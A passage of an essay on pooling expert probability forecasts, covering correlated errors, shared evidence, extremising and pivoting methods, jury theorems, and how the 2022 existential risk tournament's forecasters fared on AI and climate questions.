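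In the earlier example, v is 0.95 and r is 0.9, so an average of ten experts has a validity of 0.994. The square of the validity is the share of the variance in the truth that the estimates account for. Averaging raises this share from 90.0% to 98.9%, a factor of 1.1, which is also what Clemen and Winkler's formula gave for 0.9. This factor correctly measures how much averaging raised the explained share, but it is not the effective number of experts, because the explained share had only 10 points left to gain while the error variance fell to a tenth. Broomell and Budescu call the two formulas "essentially, equivalent", but they are equivalent only in form and measure different things.

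Hogarth concluded that a panel can gain more from adding a weaker expert than a stronger one, if the weaker expert's opinions are less correlated with those of the existing members. Suppose a panel has one expert with a validity of 0.7. Adding an equally good expert whose opinions have a correlation of 0.9 with the first expert's raises the validity of the average to 0.72. Adding an expert with a validity of 0.6 and a correlation of only 0.5 raises it to 0.75. At that correlation, the weaker expert could have a validity as low as 0.55 and still be the better choice.

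Skill matters too. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that, when people estimated correlations, accuracy improved most from averaging only those who did particularly well individually. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, averaging more physicians' probabilities, up to four, improved accuracy, but the best combination paired the two types of physician who did best on their own. Both results are consistent with Hogarth's formula, which weighs validity against similarity. Using the formula to choose a weaker outsider requires some idea of how much weaker the outsider is, and nobody has measured validity or similarity for judgments of extinction risk.

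### Does modelling the correlation beat a plain average?

The early evidence favoured simple methods. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five procedures for weighting forecasts, and two of them beat a plain average. Clemen and Winkler saw this work as consistent with their own finding that weights did well when they ignored the correlations between forecasters. In their test on economic models, they also tried a compromise, which started from the belief that the four models were equally accurate with a common error correlation of 0.7 and let the data adjust that belief. This removed the large swings that had made weights estimated from data alone perform badly, but overall the compromise was only about as accurate as the plain average.

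More recent work has improved on the plain average without estimating every correlation between experts. Ten experts have 45 pairwise correlations, too many to estimate from a short record of past forecasts. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* replaces them with one common correlation but still lets experts differ in skill. This method outperformed the alternatives in tests on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with little historical data.

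If forecasters are equally skilled and every pair's errors have the same correlation, the best weighting is the plain average. The correlation changes the best weights when skill differs, as with Ann and Ben, whose errors had variances of 1 and 4. If their errors are independent, the best weights are 80% for Ann and 20% for Ben. With a correlation of 0.3, they are 89% and 11%.

Most methods for combining experts' judgments mathematically assume that the experts are independent. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, used all the studies in a database of expert panels at Delft University of Technology to compare methods that made different assumptions about dependence. In the studies where experts' judgments were correlated, models that included the correlation forecast better. This is good evidence against assuming independence,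 but it bears less directly on the plain average, which makes no explicit assumption about correlation.

The choice of what to average can matter more than the choice of weights. In 49 panels that Cooke and colleagues analysed in 2021, averaging the experts' median estimates gave a typical error of about 1,470 times the true value, because a few very large overestimates dominated the result. Averaging the experts' probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the combined distribution cut the error to 3.8 times the true value. Weighting the distributions by each expert's past performance cut it to 2.2 times.

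## Pooling probabilities when forecasters have seen the same evidence

When experts share evidence, their combined estimate is less precise than if their evidence were independent, and the best combined estimate can also change. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied what a decision maker should believe after hearing from experts who share some information. Some of the examples concerned events with two possible outcomes, such as coin tosses.

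### Two experts and one coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely before anyone tosses it. After h heads in n tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If two experts have each seen 8 heads in 10 tosses, each estimates 9/12, or 0.75. Any average of the two estimates is also 0.75, but the right combined estimate depends on which tosses each expert saw.

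| What the two experts saw | Different tosses | Heads | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten tosses | 10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Five tosses in common, all heads | 15 | 11 | 0.71 |
| Five tosses in common, four heads | 15 | 12 | 0.76 |
| Five tosses in common, three heads | 15 | 13 | 0.82 |
| No tosses in common | 20 | 16 | 0.77 |

Both experts' tallies include the five common tosses, which the pooled estimate should count only once. If all five were heads, each expert saw only three heads in the other five tosses, and removing the duplicates lowers the estimate to 12/17, or 0.71. If only three of the five were heads, each expert's other five tosses were all heads, and the estimate rises to 14/17, or 0.82.

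A listener may know that the experts had five tosses in common but not how they fell. Given that both experts saw eight heads, the chance that the common tosses included five heads is 17%, four heads 62% and three heads 21%. Weighting the answers for these three cases by their chances gives 0.77.

Experts often can't say what information they have in common. Zeckhauser's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1971), which has the same title as Clemen's later paper, gives the example of examiners who have to agree on a grade after a doctoral candidate's oral exam. They have some impressions in common and some of their own, and sorting out which are which would be difficult and embarrassing.

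Zeckhauser also worked out how much information this loses when two investigators measure the same quantity. One has 30 measurements with an average of 3.93, the other has 40 with an average of 4.25, and 10 measurements are in both sets, but nobody knows which ones. The investigators made 60 different measurements, but their two averages together hold only as much information as 54.5 independent ones, because nobody can remove the duplicates exactly. Each average's best weight is proportional to the number of measurements that only its investigator has, 20 for the first and 30 for the second, which gives a combined estimate of 4.12.

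### Five people who each say 5%

Overlap in evidence matters far more when the event is rare. Suppose the chance of an event starts at 1%, and five people study the question and each say 5%. In odds, 1% is 1 to 99 and 5% is 1 to 19, so each person's evidence multiplied the odds by 99/19, or about 5.21.

If all five studied the same evidence, the odds should go up by this factor once, and the pooled answer is 5%. If each found separate evidence, independent given the truth, the odds should go up by this factor five times:

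1/99 × 5.21⁵ = 38.8, which is a probability of 38.8/39.8, or about 97%

If the five people amount to two independent sources, the odds are 1/99 × 5.21² = 0.274, a probability of 21.5%. Three sources would give 59%.

Even if five people each think an event is unlikely, their combined estimates could make it almost certain, because they all share the 1% starting probability. Each person's 5% already includes it, so a plain average in effect counts it five times when it should count once.

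Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, gives a proof of the general formula for two experts with independent evidence, which Easwaran and colleagues had derived in a more general form in 2016. If the experts' probabilities are y and z and the starting probability is r, then

pooled probability = yz(1 − r) / [yz(1 − r) + (1 − y)(1 − z)r]

With y and z at 5% and r at 1%, the formula gives the same 21.5%. It conflicts with Unanimity, the principle that if both experts say 5%, anyone who trusts them both should say 5%.

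Weatherson defends the formula with a case where the listener can work out exactly what each expert saw. Someone draws a marble from an urn of 25 white and 25 black marbles, marks it invisibly, and puts it in a jar with nine others. An expert who counts 7 white marbles in the jar says there is a 70% chance that the marked marble is white. If a second expert sees the same jar and also says 70%, the listener should stay at 70%. If the nine unmarked marbles are replaced before the second expert looks, and that expert also says 70%, the listener has two separate counts and should say 84%.

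Weatherson also calculated the answers for jars in which only some of the marbles are new. As the number of new marbles grows, the right answer moves away from 50% in nearly equal steps. This suggests a rule of thumb: average the answers for identical and independent evidence, weighted by how much evidence the experts share. If they share half their evidence, the rule gives about 77% here. Guessing how much they share is hard because, as Weatherson points out, people outside a field usually can't identify what its experts learned in their common training.

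### Extremising

Forecasting researchers often push a pooled probability further from the starting probability, on the grounds that the forecasters hold different evidence. They call this extremising. A common method is to average the forecasters' log-odds and multiply the result by a number greater than 1. If the starting probability is 50%, doubling the average log-odds is the same as treating the group as two independent sources who agree.

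The average of several forecasts needs adjusting even when every forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) cites earlier work showing that the average of calibrated forecasts is too close to 50%. The paper uses an example with two coins to show that no single rule can fix this. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone picks one at random. A forecaster who sees it land heads once should say there is a 2/3 chance that it is two-headed. When two forecasters both say 2/3, the pooled probability should be 2/3 if they watched the same toss and 4/5 if they watched different ones.

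Forecasts can differ for two reasons, which call for different methods. Averaging is right when forecasters have the same evidence and make small private mistakes in reading it, because it cancels the mistakes. It loses information when forecasters read their evidence correctly but have seen different parts of it. Satopää and colleagues call this second situation partial information and developed a model for it.

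In their model, all the information relevant to a question is a pool of many small pieces, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a share λ of what they see in common. The model takes the average forecast on the probit scale, which expresses a probability as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and multiplies it by

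γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / [1 + (N − 1)λ]

γ has the same formula as the effective number of experts, with the overlap λ in place of the error correlation. When everyone sees the same pieces of evidence, γ and the multiplier are both 1, so the average needs no adjustment. Suppose five forecasters each see a tenth of the pool of evidence and all say 60%. The pooled answer is 96% with no overlap, 67% with an overlap of one half, and 61% with an overlap of nine-tenths.

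Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 44 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. They came from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The test used 123 questions about world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. The researchers scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better. The plain average scored 0.132, the average of the log-odds 0.128 and the model 0.123. Always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.152.

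The gain from extremising is real but small, and Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or none. They explain that superforecasters know a great deal and work together, so each person's forecast already includes most of what the others know. The same reasoning suggests that a group of risk researchers who read and discuss one another's work would also need little extremising.

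### When extremising does harm

Extremising makes a pooled estimate less accurate when it counts shared evidence as separate. If the five people who said 5% had all read the same report, their pooled estimate should stay at 5%, and raising it to 21.5% would make it more than four times too high.

Doubling the log-odds can also push the estimate in the wrong direction. It assumes a starting probability of 50%, as Satopää and colleagues do, who describe this as the least informative choice. Under that assumption, 5% becomes 0.3%. If the starting probability is 1%, five opinions of 5% should push the estimate up. The table gives the pooled probability when everyone says 5%.

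| Starting probability | One independent source | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 21.5% | 97% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.00004% |

Forecasters can get a starting probability for an election or a troop withdrawal from how often similar events have happened. For human extinction, people who agree about everything else may disagree about the starting probability by a factor of ten or more. This disagreement matters less if the panel's evidence overlaps heavily. With two independent sources, starting probabilities between 1% and 50% lead to pooled answers between 0.3% and 21.5%, but with the equivalent of 1.2 sources, the answers range only from 2.8% to 6.8%. The average of the panel's log-odds is therefore a reasonable pooled estimate when its members have read the same material, even if they can't agree on a starting probability.

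The partial-information model assumes that every forecaster is calibrated, so overconfidence also harms the pooled estimate. If people who say 5% should be saying 2%, because they gave an argument too much weight, pooling multiplies their error by the number of independent sources the method assumes.

Any such formula can fail even when the forecasters have entirely separate evidence. Satopää and colleagues describe an abstract case that can be illustrated with parcels. A parcel comes from one of four depots, each equally likely. Of the parcels from depots A and D, 90% are damaged, and of those from B and C, 10%. One clerk learns only whether the parcel came from the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Another learns only whether it came from A and C or from B and D. Each clerk will always put the chance of damage at 50%. Together they know which depot it was, so the right pooled forecast is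 either 90% or 10%. A listener can't tell which from their forecasts alone, so the clerks would have to share what they know.

### Asking people what others will say

One way to estimate how much information a group shares is to ask each member for an estimate and a prediction of the average estimate of everyone else. Palley and Soll (2019) did this in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, and they call their method of combining the two answers pivoting.

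Suppose everyone has seen shared evidence that points to a value s, and each person also has private evidence, to which they give a weight w. In a large crowd the errors in the private evidence cancel, so if the truth is θ, the average estimate is

f = (1 − w)s + wθ

When people predict the others' estimates, they know that the others have seen s too. They don't know what private evidence the others have, so they expect it to point, on average, to their own best estimate. The average prediction is therefore

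g = (1 − w)s + wf

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives f − g = w(θ − f), so

θ = f + (f − g)/w

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the tosses that everyone saw suggest 80%, and people give equal weight to shared and private evidence. The average estimate will be 70%, and the average prediction of other people's estimates will be 75%. The prediction is closer to the shared evidence, so the gap shows the direction in which that evidence has pulled the estimates. Dividing the gap of −5 points by 0.5, the weight on private evidence, and adding the result to 70% gives 60%, the true figure.

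In practice nobody knows w. Palley and Soll's cautious minimal pivot sets w to 1 and moves the average by the gap, to 65% in the example. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) moves the average by twice the gap. He proves that, in this model, two is the largest multiple that never does worse than a plain average of a large crowd, whatever the mix of shared and private evidence.

Rilling compared these methods on data from twelve experiments, including Palley and Soll's own. In one of Palley and Soll's experiments, participants saw a common set of coin tosses and some tosses of their own. The minimal pivot reduced the typical error from 7.5 percentage points for the plain average to 5.3. When only some participants had private tosses, the error fell from 12.8 points to 10.7 with the minimal pivot and 9.4 with Rilling's version. For guesses about grocery prices, the reductions in error were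 smaller, at 6.5% with the minimal pivot and 12.5% with Rilling's version. When all the better-informed participants had seen the same extra tosses, the minimal pivot reduced the error by 8%, which could have been due to chance.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), applied a similar idea to questions with a few possible answers. They asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. Suppose 60% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predicted that 75% would. "No" is then the surprisingly popular answer, and the correct one, since the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also expect many others to get it wrong, while people who believe the capital is Philadelphia have no reason to expect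 disagreement. In the paper's experiments, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

These results come from questions with known answers, and applying the methods to catastrophes raises several problems. One is choosing the size of the correction. For each of the twelve experiments, Rilling calculated which multiple of the gap would have worked best in hindsight. The best multiple was above 1 in all twelve, above 2 in nine and above 5 in six. Finding it required the true answers, and nobody will have a set of resolved extinction questions from which to choose the multiple.

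Low probabilities cause a second problem. If the average estimate is 2% and the average prediction of others' estimates is 5%, the minimal pivot gives −1%. Rilling moved impossible values to the nearest possible one, which here would be zero, a strange result when every forecaster thinks the risk exists. Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot helped most when a coin was nearly fair and least when its chance of heads was close to 0 or 100%. They think participants believed beforehand that coins are usually fair, which pulled both their estimates and their predictions towards 50%.

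The third problem is that the methods reward people who know that their view is unusual. That makes sense for Harrisburg, where people who give the less obvious answer tend to be right. But members of a sect who expect the world to end next year also know that few people agree with them, and people who have never thought about it may predict that almost nobody believes this. If 3% say yes and people predicted 1%, "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer. On a trivia quiz, researchers can check whether people with the unusual answer tend to be right. They can collect the same data about catastrophes, as in the 2022 existential risk tournament, where participants predicted other people's forecasts, but they can't check in the same way whether the minority has better evidence or only a theory of its own.

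### Jurors who all see the same evidence

Pooling methods are meant to recover all the evidence a group has, but that evidence may still be misleading. So in the jury model of Dietrich and List, jurors who share their evidence can't be right more often than that evidence points to the truth. The model assumes that any body of evidence has an ideal verdict, the one a perfect interpreter who didn't know the truth would reach. Each juror reaches this verdict with a probability above one half, and the jurors' votes are independent once the evidence is fixed.

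The proof of the limit on accuracy first holds the evidence fixed, so that the votes behave like independent tosses of a biased coin. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reaches the ideal verdict approaches 1. The proof then averages over all the evidence that could have turned up, including misleading evidence. Dietrich and List give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to the scene of the crime.

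Suppose all jurors see the same evidence, which points the right way 90% of the time, and each juror independently reads it correctly 60% of the time. A single juror is then right 58% of the time. A jury of 101 is right about 88% of the time, close to the 90% limit for a jury of any size. If each juror were still right 58% of the time but had independent evidence, a jury of 101 would be right about 95% of the time, and a jury of 1,000 would almost never be wrong.

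A large majority doesn't help identify cases where the evidence is misleading. In a very large jury, the share of votes for the winning side approaches the chance that one juror reads the evidence correctly. That chance might be 95% if the evidence is easy to read and 55% if it is ambiguous. A 95% majority therefore shows that the evidence looks clear to almost everyone, but misleading evidence, such as a hair that blew in from somewhere else, would look just as clear.

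Shared evidence limits how far even a unanimous panel can change a probability. In the published version of the paper, Dietrich and List proved that for some standards of reasonable doubt, no jury of any size can establish guilt. They think many expert panels are in the same position because their members also share a body of evidence. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1%, and a panel of a thousand experts unanimously reads the evidence as pointing to it. If evidence of this kind points the right way 90% of the time, whether or not the event will happen, the panel's verdict can multiply the odds by at most 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises the probability to about 8%. Adding another thousand experts would leave it there, while a second body of evidence that was just as reliable and independent of the first could raise it to 45%.

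Discussion among jurors does not remove the limit. Dietrich and List count everything the jurors say to one another as part of the evidence. Discussion may bring out facts that some jurors had missed, but the majority then converges on whatever the enlarged body of evidence supports.

The theorem also assumes that each juror is more likely than not to read any piece of evidence correctly. Some evidence may mislead most people with the same training, such as an argument with a gap that their whole field tends to overlook. If each juror had only a 40% chance of reading such evidence correctly, a majority of 101 jurors would be right about 2% of the time, so a single juror would be much more reliable than the panel.

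## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its 2025 scoring

Only outcomes can show that a whole panel has misread its evidence, and forecasts of extinction have no outcomes to check against. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, partly gets around this problem because the same people forecast both human extinction and developments due within a few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers.

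### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on the risks in question. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the same numbers the other way round, but this must be a mistake, because Hadshar's own table counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

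Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts, and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for more debate and revision. Finally, the merged groups saw one another's forecasts and arguments, and everyone could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

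The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so for later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will forecast. This method measures how well someone knows current opinion, and the reward is the same whether or not that opinion is correct. The organisers also gave prizes for good written rationales.

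Clancy treats the results as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophe but warns that they may be wrong. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that the population falls below 5,000. A permanent collapse of civilisation with many survivors would not count as extinction.

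| Outcome by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, with pandemics in between. If we assume that the evidence supports one particular probability, the gap on AI is evidence of error shared within a group. In odds, 3% is 8.1 times as high as 0.38%. If both medians were within a factor of 2.8 of the right answer, they would be less than 8.1 times apart, so at least one must be off by a factor of 2.8 or more. Independent errors by individuals explain little of this, because even if each person's odds were typically off by a factor of ten, the medians of 88 and 29 people would typically be less than a factor of two apart.

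### What the participants had in common

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism (EA) meetup, according to a passage of the tournament's report that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Many of the best-known arguments about AI risk came from this movement, so many of the experts had probably encountered the same arguments before the tournament began.

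The experts who finished were also a selected group. Another commenter noted that 51% of experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the trait that kept them in the tournament may also have raised their estimates, giving them a shared error even though they never discussed the trait and may not have been aware of it.

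People who gave a high probability to one risk tended to give high probabilities to the others, so one person's estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war aren't independent. Part of each estimate seems to come from a general disposition, perhaps a sense of how fragile the world is or a habit of using larger or smaller numbers for events that seem unlikely. If a group attracts people with the same disposition, averaging their estimates doesn't remove its effect.

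The wording of the questions may have added to the error that participants shared. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if the question asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its employees thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller, since experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But every participant answered the same wording, so even a tenfold distortion would have shifted the whole panel in one direction.

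Participants could also learn from one another, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation. Participants who commented on the announcement gave simpler explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another doubted that comment threads could handle such complex topics.

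The participants' forecasts moved little during the tournament, so they evidently did not defer much to one another. The debate therefore did little to reduce their independence, but it also did little to remove any errors they had brought with them. If the two groups had disagreed mainly because they knew different facts, exchanging facts should have brought them closer. Their disagreement more likely comes from different starting probabilities, or from how far they trust a long argument about something that has never happened.

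The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on reciprocal scoring and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, which is less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. This is weak evidence that better judges see less risk, because those fifths contained 16 and 5 people respectively. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

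Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and interpreted this as a sign of confirmation-seeking. The overestimate could equally come from reasonable inference. If people expect others' private evidence to agree with their own estimate, as in Palley and Soll's model, someone with a high estimate will predict high estimates from others even without bias.

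### What the confidence intervals leave out

The tournament's report gives a 95% confidence interval for each group's median. A commenter on the announcement observed that the upper bounds for extinction from any cause by 2100 were only two to five times the lower bounds. Another replied that the interval describes what the median person of that type would forecast and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

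Such an interval shows roughly where the median would fall if the organisers recruited another 88 superforecasters in the same way. For that purpose, it is reasonable to treat the respondents as independent draws from a larger group. Estimating how far the median may lie from the truth requires a wider interval, because the new recruits would share the first group's common error.

Clemen and Winkler's formula gives the correction. Correlated errors multiply the variance of an average by 1 + (J − 1)ρ, so they multiply the width of its interval by the square root of that. For 80 people with an error correlation of 0.2, the factor is

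√(1 + 79 × 0.2) = √16.8 = 4.1

The scatter of the answers contains only the private part of the error, here 80% of the variance, so an interval calculated from it must be widened by a larger factor, 4.6. The tournament used medians, which are noisier than averages, so its intervals start out wider and need less widening. If the answers follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, the factor for a median is 3.7. Four is a fair round number for both factors.

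Making an interval four times as wide on the log-odds scale raises the ratio between the odds at its bounds to the fourth power. Suppose the superforecasters' 1% has an interval from 0.7% to 1.4%, an odds ratio of about two, and the experts' 6% has one from 3.6% to 10%, an odds ratio of about three. These intervals are far apart, which would suggest that the two groups cannot both be roughly right. After widening, they run from 0.25% to 3.9% and from 0.7% to 36%, so they overlap.

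The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. The 80 people's interval would need to be 2.2 times as wide with a correlation of 0.05, and 5.7 times as wide with 0.4. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors about extinction, but scored forecasts can show how large it is for other questions.

### The 2025 scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions out of 172, on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

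| Test of AI systems | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four misses are closer to one miss than to four independent ones, because all four results depend on how quickly AI improves in general and so tend to happen together. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. The chance of all four cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results were therefore one serious surprise, about the pace of AI, and scoring more benchmarks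 of the same kind would not provide much more evidence about how good these forecasters are in general.

On climate technology, both groups erred in the opposite direction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both questions. In both fields, the two groups' errors had the same sign, so averaging their forecasts would still have given a wrong answer.

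The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations of individual scores apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

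Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was still only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend.

Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so the 2025 scores don't show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% deserves more weight. The test is also limited, since only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at judging whether an AI system would seek power.

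### Calculating the effective number from scores

Scored forecasts allow a direct estimate of the effective number of experts. If a typical member's squared error, averaged over many questions, is σ², and the squared error of the panel's average is σ²/n_eff, then

n_eff = typical member's squared error / squared error of the panel's average

If the panel's squared error is 40% of a typical member's, n_eff is 1/0.4, or 2.5. For a panel of 169, this corresponds to an error correlation of 0.40.

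If three forecasters expect an AI system to score 40, 50 and 60 on a test and it scores 60, their squared errors are 400, 100 and 0, which average 167. The average forecast is 50, with a squared error of 100, so the ratio of the average squared error to the squared error of the average forecast is 1.7. The difference between the two errors, 67, is the variance of the three forecasts around their own average. This difference equals the variance for any set of forecasts and any outcome, so the reduction in squared error from averaging depends only on how much the panel's forecasts differ.

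The two squared errors have to be averaged over many questions, because on any one question luck can put the truth in the middle of the forecasts or far outside them. This method has the advantage of counting a bias shared by the whole panel as common error. The usual correlation leaves that bias out, as the earlier example of a shared overestimate showed.

The institute's summary expresses in standard deviations the gain from taking the median, which is not enough to determine n_eff. Suppose participants' squared errors average 0.20. If their standard deviation is 0.12, an improvement of one standard deviation lowers the error to 0.08, and n_eff is 2.5. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the error falls only to 0.15, and n_eff is 1.3. Calculating n_eff for this tournament requires the raw squared errors of the participants and of the combined forecast.

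Questions with yes-or-no answers need a further correction, because some of the squared error comes from luck that affects every forecaster equally. Suppose that a typical member scores 0.20 and the panel 0.17, a ratio of about 1.2, but even someone who knew the right probabilities would score 0.15. Subtracting 0.15 from both scores leaves 0.05 and 0.02, a ratio of 2.5. The raw ratio is too low, and correcting it requires an estimate of how predictable the events were, which for a one-off event is itself a matter of judgment.

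### Too slow on AI, year after year

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in contests to predict benchmark scores, which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the actual scores were in the far right tail of what both AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. The open forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself made the most accurate forecasts. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. One of the benchmarks in these contests was MATH, which the tournament's participants also underestimated in 2022.

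The tournament's forecasters may have underestimated AI benchmarks because they expected slow growth in training spending and efficiency, which would lower their forecasts for every benchmark that depends on them. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. Epoch also estimated that the efficiency of training methods would improve by a factor of 1.6 to 4.5 a year, while the superforecasters expected 1.2 to 1.6 and the experts 1.4 to 1.7.

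Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up after the tournament. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

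Todd joined that panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also underestimated how much OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning by now. Superforecasters expected $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026.

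Todd attributes the slow forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how fast benchmark scores grow when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Other careful forecasters looking at the same charts could easily have made both mistakes, and averaging their forecasts would not have corrected them.

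AI forecasters have made the same error. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Adding an AI forecaster to a panel therefore may not add the outside opinion to which the formula gives so much weight. Alexander refers readers to Todd for further examples, so the two articles are not separate confirmations. Alexander also notes that some experts deny there is a problem.

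Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a team including Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by their quantitative measures AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. Todd's own forecast of AI company revenue may also turn out to be too high. The forecasters in the middle of the range, who determine the median, shared the error of predicting progress that was too slow.

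### Does the miss carry over to extinction?

A forecaster can misjudge benchmark scores and still be right about extinction, because benchmark results bear directly only on how soon advanced AI arrives. The tournament teams' written arguments, which Hadshar summarises, also covered whether AI could overcome the logistics of killing everyone, whether it would bother to kill people in remote places, whether developers would give it control of critical systems, and whether its goals would conflict with ours.

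Forecasts of AI's effects have also been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Extinction would be an effect, so this supports the view that errors in forecasting abilities do not carry over to forecasts of extinction. But the evidence covers only a short period, when systems were far weaker than the ones people worry about.

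The tournament's report found surprisingly high agreement between the people most worried about AI and those least worried on 45 short-range indicators. Karger and colleagues likewise found that strong proponents of AI risk were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. Because both groups made largely the same errors on the short-range questions, those errors don't show which group is right about extinction.

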